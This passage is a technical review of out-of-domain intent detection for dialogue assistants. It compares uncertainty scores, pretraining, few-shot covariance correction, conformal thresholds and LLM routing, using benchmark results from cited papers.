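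The constraint also made classifiers less accurate when familiar objects looked different from those in training. For example, the paper tested digit classifiers on digits with altered colours. A network that has to preserve colour differences may treat them as relevant to the digit's identity. Similarly, an intent classifier forced to preserve differences in spelling or politeness might do worse on supported requests in unfamiliar wording, which a dialogue system should accept.

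MIR correlated strongly on rotated digits, but it was not a general solution either. In the same paper, reconstruction improved accuracy slightly on altered digits but not on CIFAR-100, and it did not improve detection.

### Uncertainty about familiar inputs in altered form

Dialogue systems also receive supported requests that have been altered, such as by typing or speech recognition errors. For these, the uncertainty score should indicate whether the predicted intent is likely to be right. Postels and colleagues tested this ability on images. They added 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five severity levels, and simulated driving scenes with rain and fading daylight.

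AUROC in this table is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. In the last two columns, the networks label every pixel of a street scene. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
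| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |

DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 and on street scenes. SNGP beat softmax entropy in three of the four tests and matched it on simulated driving, where Postels and colleagues wrongly count SNGP as better. SNGP fell short of the deep ensemble in every test, though only slightly on street scenes.

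DDU and SNGP both use spectral normalization in a residual network, but DDU did much worse, and on simulated driving it did worse than chance. The two methods differ mainly in how they score uncertainty. SNGP uses its class probabilities, which reflect both the prediction and the distance from the data, while DDU uses a density score that does not depend on the prediction. An unusual input can be easy to classify and a typical one can be ambiguous, so density alone predicts errors poorly.

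The test is somewhat unfair to DDU, which uses density only to detect unfamiliar inputs and measures ambiguity with softmax entropy. But it shows that even if spectral normalization preserves distances, that does not make a score useful for every purpose. A dialogue system that relies on density alone could reject many requests it would have classified correctly.

The constraint also slows training. Postels and colleagues found that DDU and SNGP took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network, at 2.26 and 2.47 milliseconds per image against 1.14. DDU's training differs from the ordinary network's mainly in its use of spectral normalization. Prediction was only slightly slower, at 0.44 milliseconds for SNGP against 0.36 for the ordinary network.

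### Evidence for the role of pretraining

Pretraining can change the results far more than a distance constraint does. Postels and colleagues also tested DCU, which fits one Gaussian to each class, as DDU does, but replaces DDU's Lipschitz constraint with pretraining. This pretraining teaches the network to recognise altered copies of the same picture and to tell different pictures apart.

With CIFAR-10 as in-domain data, DCU had an AUROC of 0.992 against house numbers and 0.921 against CIFAR-100, while DDU had 0.663 and 0.638. The comparison exaggerates the effect of pretraining, because DCU also trained for longer and with more data augmentation. DDU's result on house numbers also varied between runs, with a spread of 0.073. With CIFAR-100 as in-domain data and CIFAR-10 as out-of-domain data, the two methods were about equal, at 0.755 for DCU and 0.764 for DDU.

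*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* isolates the effect of pretraining more cleanly by keeping the method and network the same. The next table shows DUE's results on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a common residual network. AUROC is averaged over five out-of-domain datasets.

| Pretraining data | AUROC | In-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 72.4% |
| A tenth of CIFAR-100 | 0.724 | 63.9% |
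| All of CIFAR-100 | 0.817 | 76.4% |
| All of CIFAR-100, with strong noise | 0.749 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.902 | 82.4% |

Pretraining on large, varied datasets raised AUROC by about 0.10, while pretraining on small or noisy ones lowered it. Part of the gain probably comes from the better classifier, since accuracy rose by ten percentage points. STL-10, one of the five out-of-domain datasets, consists of pictures from ImageNet, so the encoder may already have seen some of the test images.

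Dialogue systems have a similar overlap. BERT's pretraining text covers football and music, so requests about them fall outside the data used to train a banking assistant's intent classifier, but within the topics its encoder was pretrained on. The encoder can separate these requests from banking requests before it is trained on any intent labels.

Attention does not seem to harm detection, even though it has no Lipschitz bound. When the same paper replaced ResNet-50 with Swin, an image transformer of similar size, DUE's average AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.899 with Swin and 0.902 with ResNet-50. NatPN's density-based score had an average AUROC of 0.902 with Swin and 0.891 with ResNet-50.

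The dialogue results also favour pretraining as an explanation. Podolskiy and colleagues matched SNGP's score on CLINC150 by using Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, and they scored higher with RoBERTa, which had more pretraining.

Their measurements of RoBERTa suggest that a good detector does not need to preserve distances in general. If the utterances' representations are about as long as the intents' centres, a typical utterance is about 6 from its own intent's centre, and different centres are about 28 apart. Fine-tuning has gathered differently worded requests for the same intent into tight clusters and spaced the intents almost evenly, even though some are much closer in meaning than others.

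Detection only requires out-of-domain utterances to fall outside these clusters. Pretraining makes this likely for a question about football, because the pretrained encoder already places it far from banking requests, and fine-tuning on banking intents does not directly train the encoder to move them closer together. Pretraining helps less with "close my savings account", which shares its subject and most of its words with supported requests.

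## Which out-of-domain inputs are missed?

Detectors most often miss near out-of-domain requests, which share their subject or wording with a supported intent. The standard benchmarks contain too few of these requests to measure how much worse detection is on them. Detectors also do worse when there are few training examples per intent, when there are many intents, and when a request depends on earlier turns of the conversation.

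### Requests close to a supported intent

*Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers* (2018) uses an air travel system to illustrate the problem. The system can easily recognise a banking request as out-of-domain, but an unsupported question about flights is harder to recognise because it uses almost the same language as the training data.

Podolskiy and colleagues' best detector, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance, still missed some out-of-domain requests that resemble supported ones. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message but none for reading one, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as a request to send a text. It also matched a question about Jennifer Aniston's age to the intent for asking the assistant's age. Each request differs from a supported one only in the action or the person, and feature collapse can erase that difference. Podolskiy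 and colleagues call such pairs the method's greatest remaining challenge.

The most extreme errors on CLINC150 were wrong labels. For example, "give me the weather forecast for today" is marked out-of-domain although the dataset has a weather intent, so a detector that accepts it is correct but is scored as wrong. If 2% of the out-of-domain test utterances were mislabeled in this way, a perfect detector would rank each of them as more out-of-domain than about half of the in-domain utterances, and its AUROC would be 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.99. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance already scores 0.984, so further gains on this dataset may be weak evidence of better detection.

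Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, tested unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones. They first checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-domain utterances and found that only four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. They then built harder tests by removing some intents from a single domain. Their banking assistant, for instance, supports paying a bill and checking its amount, but not asking when it is due. They also held out 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77, a banking dataset.

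The table shows their results for RoBERTa with softmax confidence and five training examples per intent. "General" refers to CLINC150's own out-of-domain utterances.

| Supported intents | Out-of-domain caught, near | Out-of-domain caught, general | In-domain accuracy, near test | In-domain accuracy, general test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in banking | 78.4% | 97.0% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| 10 in credit cards | 86.8% | 96.7% | 64.5% | 81.2% |
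| 50 in BANKING77 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 43.0% | 62.1% |

In-domain accuracy counts a wrongly rejected request as an error. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test, so the two halves of the table need to be read together. The banking row gives the cleanest comparison because in-domain accuracy is the same in both tests, while the share of missed requests rose from 3.0% in the general test to 21.6% in the near test. In the other two rows, the detector caught more of the near requests, but in-domain accuracy was 17 to 19 points lower than in the general test. On BANKING77, more than half of the requests it rejected as out-of-domain were valid.

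More training data did not solve the problem. With ten examples per intent, the banking detector caught 86.4% of near requests, but its in-domain accuracy fell to 76.6%, compared with 89.2% in the general test. With the full training set, RoBERTa assigned higher confidence to near requests.

Shared keywords explain only part of the confusion. Zhang and colleagues hid the five most common words shared by each pair of confused intents, and RoBERTa still mixed up most of the pairs. In a question about when a water bill was due, hiding five words left little more than "what day" and "my water", but RoBERTa predicted the intent for checking a bill's amount with a confidence of 0.84.

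These tests used softmax confidence, so they do not show how often a distance score would make the same mistakes. Ren and colleagues designed relative Mahalanobis distance for near inputs and tested it on CLINC150 with BERT. Without fine-tuning, it raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the intents, ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.979, the relative version 0.976 and softmax confidence 0.970. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most features that do not help distinguish classes, which leaves little for the relative version to correct. They treat CLINC150 as a test of near detection, but the check by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it is an easy one.

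### Results from deployed assistants

Business chatbots often receive near out-of-domain requests, because customers usually ask about the company's own products. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, compared two ways of handling these requests on IBM's platform for virtual assistants. One adds an out-of-domain class to the classifier. The other measures the distance from an utterance's sentence embedding to the nearest training example and lowers the classifier's confidence as that distance grows.

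| Method | Near requests caught | Other out-of-domain requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| Confidence lowered by distance | 80.8% | 71.4% |

Both methods were trained on near out-of-domain examples from the same held-out intents as the near requests in the test. The extra class learned to recognise those intents but missed two-thirds of the requests on other subjects. The distance method generalised much better. The two columns average over different groups of datasets, so comparing methods is more reliable than comparing kinds of request.

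Scores were much lower on HINT3, three collections of queries from deployed chatbots. The distance method had an average AUROC of 0.926 across all the datasets but 0.828 on HINT3, where it caught only 54.9% of out-of-domain queries. HINT3 has few training examples, spread unevenly across the intents. Its queries may also be harder than those that crowd workers write for benchmarks.

In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) report an even larger failure on queries to a shopping assistant at Amazon. A small fine-tuned sentence encoder caught 2 of 91 out-of-domain queries. It caught 14 after they added artificial out-of-domain examples, made by deleting keywords from training sentences or replacing them with random strings. They chose settings for the best overall F1 score, and in-domain queries outnumbered out-of-domain ones by almost nine to one, so the settings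 probably favoured accepting queries as in-domain. The result therefore reflects the choice of threshold as well as how well the model's score separates the two kinds of query.

### Misleading wording

A user can also word an unsupported request so that it resembles a supported one, by accident or on purpose. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2024) simulated this with harmless questions that contain two words typical of an intent but mean something else. For the intent to change the language, one such question was whether French and English are official languages in Canada. With BERT and softmax confidence, AUROC fell from 0.968 on general out-of-domain utterances to 0.914 on these questions for CLINC150, and from 0.964 to 0.810 for BANKING77. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BANKING77's in-domain requests, the classifier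 also accepted 64% of the misleading questions, compared with 21% of the general utterances. Training on such questions raised AUROC on unseen ones to 0.988 for CLINC150 and 0.996 for BANKING77. However, ChatGPT wrote both the training and the test questions, so the classifier may have partly learned its style. A person trying to mislead the system can also choose wording that the training data does not cover.

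### Few training examples

A new assistant may have only five or ten example utterances per intent. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) shows why ordinary Mahalanobis distance fails here. Computing the distance requires inverting a covariance matrix. ROSTD has 12 intents, so five examples of each give 60 points, while RoBERTa's representations have 768 dimensions. The points vary in at most 59 independent directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 709, the estimated variance is zero, so the matrix is *singular*, meaning it has no inverse.

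Software can substitute a *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the covariance matrix only in the directions where the data vary. The distance then ignores differences in all other directions, which may be the ones a detector needs. Suppose an intent has two training utterances, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so its centre is at (0, 0) and all the variance is in the first direction. A new utterance at (0, 5) is far from both examples, but the pseudoinverse gives it a distance of zero from the centre, compared with 1 for each training utterance.

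To check that the covariance estimate was at fault, Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 60 utterances and varied only the amount of data used to estimate the covariance matrix. Increasing that data from 60 points to about 30,000 raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.989 and reduced the share of in-domain utterances wrongly rejected at 95% detection from 38% to 4%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 points. Five examples per intent were therefore enough to train a useful encoder but too few to estimate the covariance of its representations well.

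A new assistant does not have 30,000 utterances, so Talur and colleagues correct the matrix with *shrinkage*:

$$\mathbf{\Sigma}_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{\Sigma} + \alpha\, \frac{\text{tr}(\mathbf{\Sigma})}{d}\, \mathbf{I}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\text{tr}(\mathbf{\Sigma})/d$ is the average variance per dimension. The formula mixes the estimated matrix with one that has this average variance in every direction, so no direction has a variance of zero. Talur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 throughout. In the example, the variances change from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. The squared distance of the new utterance rises from 0 to 25/0.05 = 500, while that of the training utterances is 1.05.

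The next table shows AUROC with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 random samples of training data. The *energy score* is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Like the Dempster-Shafer score, it depends on the absolute size of the logits.

| Dataset | Points for the covariance | Mahalanobis, uncorrected | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
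|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| SNIPS, 5 of 7 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.950 |

The correction helped most when there were few points. CLINC150 gained little because its 150 intents, with five examples each, supply 750 points, almost as many as there are dimensions. With ten examples per intent, it had 1,500 points, and the scores were nearly the same without the correction (0.9607) and with it (0.9605).

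Shrinkage clearly fixes Mahalanobis distance, but the corrected distance is only slightly better than other scores. On ROSTD with 12 intents, it beat the energy score by 0.005, while each method's results varied by about 0.03 between samples. The exact correction also matters little. Setting all correlations between dimensions to zero worked nearly as well as shrinkage, and slightly better on SNIPS.

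SNGP has a similar safeguard, because its ridge keeps the precision matrix invertible. Talur and colleagues did not test SNGP, so it is unclear how well SNGP detects out-of-domain requests with so little data.

*DROID* (2025), a more recent paper, also reports its largest gains with little training data. Its method combines the representations of two sentence encoders, one general and one adapted to the assistant's domain, and improves out-of-domain F1 by 8% to 20% over recent methods. It also trains on artificial out-of-domain examples and on unrelated text, so the gain does not come from the encoders alone.

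### The number of intents

An assistant's list of intents usually grows over time, and each new intent gives an out-of-domain utterance another cluster it might fall into. If an utterance has a 0.1% chance of landing inside any one cluster, independently of the others, the detector has a 2% chance of accepting it with 20 intents and a 14% chance with 150.

Talur and colleagues observed this effect by training on subsets of CLINC150's intents while keeping the out-of-domain utterances the same. Going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the distance from an out-of-domain utterance to the nearest intent centre by 20%. With all 150 intents, the average distance between in-domain and out-of-domain data was 37% lower. Detection also became worse, which the shorter distances would not explain if in-domain utterances had moved closer to their centres by the same proportion.

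As a developer adds intents, out-of-domain utterances move closer to the centres. If the threshold stays the same, more of these utterances fall below it, and the assistant accepts requests that it used to reject. The developer therefore needs to recheck the threshold whenever they add intents.

Large language models that choose an intent from a list in their prompt also detect out-of-domain inputs less well when the list is longer. In *Beyond the Known* (2024), ChatGPT detected out-of-domain banking requests best with five intents and became steadily worse as the list grew. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), every language model tested was better at detection when it had fewer intents to choose from.

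Broader intents can also make detection worse. Arora and colleagues merged up to five narrow intents into one and found that language models became much worse at detecting out-of-domain inputs, while a small fine-tuned classifier declined less. A broad intent such as "account services" doesn't make clear whether it includes closing an account.

### Requests that depend on earlier turns

"Yes, the second one" may or may not be a supported request, depending on what the assistant has just offered. In *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance Handling With Counterfeit Data Augmentation*, Lee and Shalyminov (2019) argued that a detector should therefore consider the conversation, and trained one on dialogues with artificial out-of-domain turns added.

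Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts*, measured how much context helps BERT-base detectors on STAR, a dataset of task-oriented dialogues with 150 intents and about six earlier turns per utterance. Giving a softmax-confidence detector the whole conversation instead of only the latest utterance raised out-of-domain F1 from 14.1 to 19.7 and F1 on the supported intents from 17.3 to 41.0. On a smaller version of the dataset, however, adding the conversation lowered the score of a detector that learns boundaries around each intent from 21.3 to 18.2, perhaps because long histories contain much that is irrelevant to the current request.

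Even with context, the standard methods did badly. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an out-of-domain F1 of 21.2, and Lee and Shalyminov's method reached 5.3. Lang and colleagues' method, Caro, reached 54.8. It first trains a rough detector on artificial examples, uses it to find likely out-of-domain utterances in unlabelled conversations, and then trains again on those utterances. Without the unlabelled conversations, Caro's score fell to 21.5, so they account for almost all of its advantage over the Mahalanobis detector.

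These scores are not comparable with the AUROC figures for single utterances. Two features of the test also affect them. First, Lang and colleagues count utterances labelled "ambiguous" in STAR as out-of-domain, although an assistant could resolve many of these with a question. Distance scores are not designed to flag ambiguous utterances. Second, the unlabelled data contained all the out-of-domain utterances from the training set but only 30% of the in-domain ones. A real assistant's logs may contain a smaller share of out-of-domain requests, which would make them harder to find.

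### Speech recognition errors and other languages

A voice assistant's detector receives the speech recogniser's text, which may differ from what the user said. *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant* (2019) gives the example "Can you forget that private with 10%", probably a recognition error, and treats it as out-of-domain because its intent is unclear. *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting* (2018) also counts utterances with severe recognition errors as out-of-domain. Rejecting such text is sensible even if the user made a supported request, because the assistant can ask them to repeat it.

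Distance is likely to catch speech recognition errors only when they produce strange sentences. If a recogniser turns "unblock my card" into "block my card", the text is a typical example of a supported intent, and nothing in it reveals the mistake. The recogniser's confidence score might help in such cases.

There is little evidence on whether distance-aware detectors miss garbled speech, because CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS test detectors on clean text. The Korean experiment by Shin and colleagues treated garbled speech as a separate class, so it does not show whether distance alone would have flagged it. *RADDLE* (2020), a benchmark for whole dialogue systems, tests speech errors and out-of-domain utterances separately.

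Evidence from other languages is also limited. Larson and colleagues collected CLINC150 only in English. Each utterance has one intent, so the dataset does not cover requests such as "check my balance and order me a pizza", where a banking assistant supports only the first half. Qian and colleagues report that their distance method brought similar gains in many European languages. They did not test utterances that mix languages, although they often see them in deployed chatbots. They also name misspellings, emojis and slang as common problems. All of these can cause a detector that uses a distance score to reject a supported request.

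## How does an uncertainty score guard a language understanding component?

An uncertainty score protects a dialogue system only if a rule uses it to decide what the system does with the classifier's proposed intent. The system can act on the intent, ask the user a clarifying question, decline the request, or pass the request to a person or a larger model. The best choice depends on how likely the intent is to be wrong and how bad each possible mistake would be.

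### Choosing the cheapest response

Chow's rule, from 1970, covers the simplest case, in which the system either acts or abstains. Let a wrong action have a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of $c$. If the top intent has probability $p$ of being correct, acting has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the system should act only if $p > 1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example $c = 0.2$, which puts the threshold at 0.8. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a general form of the rule in which $c$ can vary between inputs.

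A dialogue system needs that flexibility because mistakes about some intents do more harm than mistakes about others. Suppose reading out a balance by mistake is twice as bad for the user as having to answer a clarifying question. Then $c$ is 1/2, and the assistant should read out the balance whenever its confidence is above 0.5. If a mistaken transfer is 20 times as bad as a clarifying question, $c$ is 1/20, and the assistant should transfer money only when its confidence is above 0.95.

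When an assistant has more than two possible responses, it can compare their expected losses. In the invented example below, a wrong action has a loss of 2 units for "check balance" and 20 for "transfer money" or "report lost card", which blocks the card. A clarifying question offers the two most likely intents and has a loss of 1. If neither is right, the assistant passes the user to a person, which adds 3. Passing the user on immediately also has a loss of 3. Declining has a loss of 4 if the assistant supports the request and 0 if it doesn't.

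| Utterance | Probability of top intent | Of top two | Of any supported intent | Act | Ask | Decline | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what is my balance | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| shift fifty to my other account | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| who won the match last night | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.98 | 3.94 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| the machine swallowed my plastic | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 18.00 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.00 |

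The assistant should read out the balance, ask about the transfer, decline the football question, and pass the customer with the swallowed card to a person.

These probabilities are hard to obtain. Softmax assigns no probability to the case where no intent is right. A Mahalanobis distance or an SNGP variance reflects how unfamiliar a request is, but converting it into a probability requires labelled out-of-domain examples and an estimate of how common such requests are. A simpler design uses one threshold on the distance score to decide whether the request is in-domain, and another on the class probability to decide whether to act or ask the user.

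Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate whether a question is worth asking. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action under the system's current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ its beliefs after the answer $y$. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the system asks only if this exceeds the cost of the question. For example, suppose "Sort out my card payment" has a 0.6 probability of meaning "pay a bill" and 0.4 of meaning "dispute a charge", and the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6. Acting after a clear answer is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.4. A question that could not change the action is worth nothing, however uncertain the system is.

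Dong and colleagues tested this rule with language model agents that played guessing games, diagnosed patients, chose flights and shopped. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnoses worth ten times as much, the rule scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which supports letting the threshold depend on the stakes. However, a language model has to estimate the probabilities and simulate answers to every candidate question, and a fast intent classifier is supposed to avoid that much computation.

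People also take uncertainty and stakes into account. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked about 120 participants how they would respond to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" When the instruction was ambiguous, for example because there were two cabinets instead of one, ratings for asking a question rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. A third option did not raise them further. When mistakes had worse consequences, the ratings rose by only about 4 points.

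### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the uncertainty scores on in-domain validation data. CLINC150 has 3,000 in-domain validation utterances, so a developer who tolerates 5% false rejections sets the threshold so that 150 of them score above it. This requires no out-of-domain data, but it doesn't measure how many out-of-domain requests the detector will catch. Random scores would meet the same 5% target while catching only 5% of out-of-domain requests.

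With a few known out-of-domain examples, the developer can choose a threshold that aims for a particular detection rate. CLINC150 has 100 such examples for validation. If the detector catches 95 of them, the true rate for similar requests is probably between 89% and 98%. The rate could be much lower for different requests, so a detector whose threshold was chosen with football questions may miss "close my savings account".

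*Conformal calibration* makes a small correction to the quantile method and thereby obtains a guarantee. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply it to detection scores. They set aside $n$ in-domain utterances that played no part in training and give each new utterance $x$ a *p-value*:

$$\hat{u}(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

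Here $s$ is the uncertainty score, and the numerator counts the calibration utterances that score at least as high as the new one. (The formula in the paper reverses the inequality.) The system rejects the utterance if its p-value is at most $\alpha$, the tolerated rate of false rejections. With 3,000 calibration utterances and $\alpha = 0.05$, it rejects an utterance if at most 149 of them score at least as high. The correction hardly matters with this much data, but with fewer than 19 calibration utterances, no p-value can be as low as 0.05, so the system rejects nothing.

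*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this guarantee appeals to operators because they can choose a tolerable false alarm rate in advance instead of discovering it after deployment. The guarantee holds for almost any score, good or bad, so it does not ensure that the system detects out-of-domain inputs.

It also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that new in-domain utterances come from the same source as the calibration utterances, so their order carries no information. Calibration data from crowd workers can violate this condition as soon as the system is in use, because real customers write differently.

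Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average rejection rate over all in-domain requests. If one intent accounts for 1% of them, the detector could reject every request for that intent and still keep the overall rate below 5%. A developer who needs to protect a rare but important intent, such as reporting fraud, has to check that intent's rejection rate separately.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set, the false rejection rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points for 3,000 calibration utterances and 2.1 points for 100. Novello and colleagues confirmed the formula on images of house numbers by comparing 53 separate calibration sets.

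A stricter threshold can allow for this variation. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose one that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a stated probability. To be 90% sure of staying below 5%, a developer with 3,000 calibration utterances should aim for 4.5%. A developer with only 100 should aim for 2%, so the detector will miss more out-of-domain requests.

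Chat logs can supply calibration data, but they contain unlabelled out-of-domain requests. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why such contamination tends to make standard conformal tests reject too few inputs. For example, suppose 10% of a log is out-of-domain and all of those requests score higher than the valid ones. A threshold that rejects the top 5% of the log then rejects no valid requests but misses half of the out-of-domain ones.

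### A guarantee for clarifying questions

Conformal calibration can also choose the options in a clarifying question. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method developed with the Dutch bank ING. The method uses calibration data to find a cutoff that the softmax probability of the right intent exceeds in, say, 99% of cases. For a new utterance, the system lists every intent above the cutoff. If there is only one, it acts. If there are two to seven, it asks the user to choose. If there are more, it asks the user to rephrase or passes them to a person.

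On the in-domain part of CLINC150, the list contained the right intent 99% of the time, and 97% of lists had only one intent. Real requests from Dutch banking data with 61 intents were much harder. Den Hengst and colleagues lowered the target to 90% and achieved 91%, but only a quarter of the lists had a single intent, and the method rejected 11% of requests as too ambiguous. An assistant with these settings would answer about two-thirds of requests with a question offering 3.5 options on average.

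The guarantee applies only to utterances that match one of the classifier's intents. If the classifier gives "check balance" a probability of 0.99 for a football question, the list of possible intents has one entry and the assistant reads out the balance. When den Hengst and colleagues used rejection to detect out-of-domain inputs on CLINC150, the standard settings gave an F1 of 0.07. Tuning the settings on known out-of-domain examples raised it to 0.91, but those settings would also make the assistant ask many long questions about ordinary requests.

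A system can avoid this conflict by using a distance score to screen out unfamiliar requests before it builds the list. Novello and colleagues suggest building the list itself from a score such as Mahalanobis distance instead of the softmax probability. In their image experiments, Mahalanobis distance outperformed the usual score.

### The effect of base rates

The share of flagged requests that are really out-of-domain depends heavily on how common such requests are. If $\pi$ is their share of traffic, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of valid requests it wrongly flags, then

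$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance, the best detector in the CLINC150 comparison, wrongly flagged 6.8% of in-domain requests when it caught 95% of out-of-domain requests. On that test set, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 out-of-domain requests and wrongly flag 306 of the 4,500 in-domain ones, for a precision of 76%. The next table applies the same two rates to 10,000 requests.

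| Out-of-domain share | Out-of-domain requests caught | Valid requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2%, as in CLINC150 | 1,727 | 556 | 76% |
| 5% | 475 | 646 | 42% |
| 1% | 95 | 673 | 12% |

When 5% of requests are out-of-domain, most of the requests the detector flags are valid. To reach 90% precision while still catching as many out-of-domain requests, it could wrongly flag at most 0.56% of valid requests, a twelfth of its current rate.

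The share of out-of-domain queries varies greatly between assistants. In two test sets that Arora and colleagues built from queries to a deployed shopping assistant, 10% and 27% were out-of-domain. In Powerplay11, the part of HINT3 from an online gaming chatbot, about 68% are. Test sets may not reflect ordinary traffic, so a developer should estimate the share by labelling a random sample of real requests.

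A limit on the false rejection rate does not limit the share of flagged requests that are false alarms. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on this share, which hold for every threshold at once. The bounds apply to a batch of inputs, so they suit a team that reviews a day's flagged requests better than an assistant that must answer each user immediately.

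Low precision matters less if flagged requests get a second check. If 5% of requests are out of domain, the detector flags 1,121 of 10,000. If the assistant declines them all, it turns away 646 customers with valid requests. If it passes them to a larger model instead, those customers may only have to wait a little longer.

### A deployed classifier with a language model behind it

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement at the Zürich company Telepathy Labs. The intent classifier, a DistilBERT model with no special training for out-of-domain detection, was already handling tens of thousands of interactions a day. Depending on an uncertainty score, the system either accepts the classifier's prediction or sends the utterance to Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion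 weights.

The score comes from a clustering method called NNK-Means rather than from SNGP. NNK-Means learns a set of reference vectors from the representations of the training utterances, reconstructs a new utterance's representation from these vectors, and uses the reconstruction error as the uncertainty score. Like a distance score, the error tends to be large for a representation unlike those in the training data, but the classifier's training does not prevent feature collapse. Entropy and energy scores gave similar or somewhat worse results, so the system does not depend on NNK-Means.

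For an uncertain utterance, the language model receives descriptions of the classifier's three likeliest intents and either picks one or labels the utterance out-of-domain. Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned it on only five utterances per intent. They used each utterance twice, once with the classifier's top three intents and the correct label, and once with three wrong intents and the label "out-of-domain". The training therefore requires no real out-of-domain requests. But it teaches the model to detect when none of three intents fits, which can also happen with a supported request. If the classifier ranks the right intent fourth, the model's best option is to reject a valid request.

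Their main test set, *BookData*, contains 6,492 real utterances that they labelled by hand with 42 intents. They also used the three HINT3 datasets. The table shows F1 over all classes at three thresholds and with every utterance sent to the language model.

| Utterances sent to the language model | Curekart | SOFMattress | Powerplay11 | BookData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few (threshold 0.15) | 0.727 | 0.764 | 0.677 | 0.852 |
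| More (0.10) | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.701 | 0.857 |
| Many (0.05) | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.710 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.787 | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| All, without fine-tuning | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.545 | 0.748 |

On every dataset, sending many utterances to the language model worked slightly better than sending all of them, so letting the classifier handle the confident cases did not reduce accuracy. On the HINT3 datasets, the average F1 was 0.761, slightly above the 0.752 of the best method from Arora and colleagues. On BookData, the threshold made almost no difference. The results do not include the deployed classifier on its own, so they don't show how much the language model adds there.

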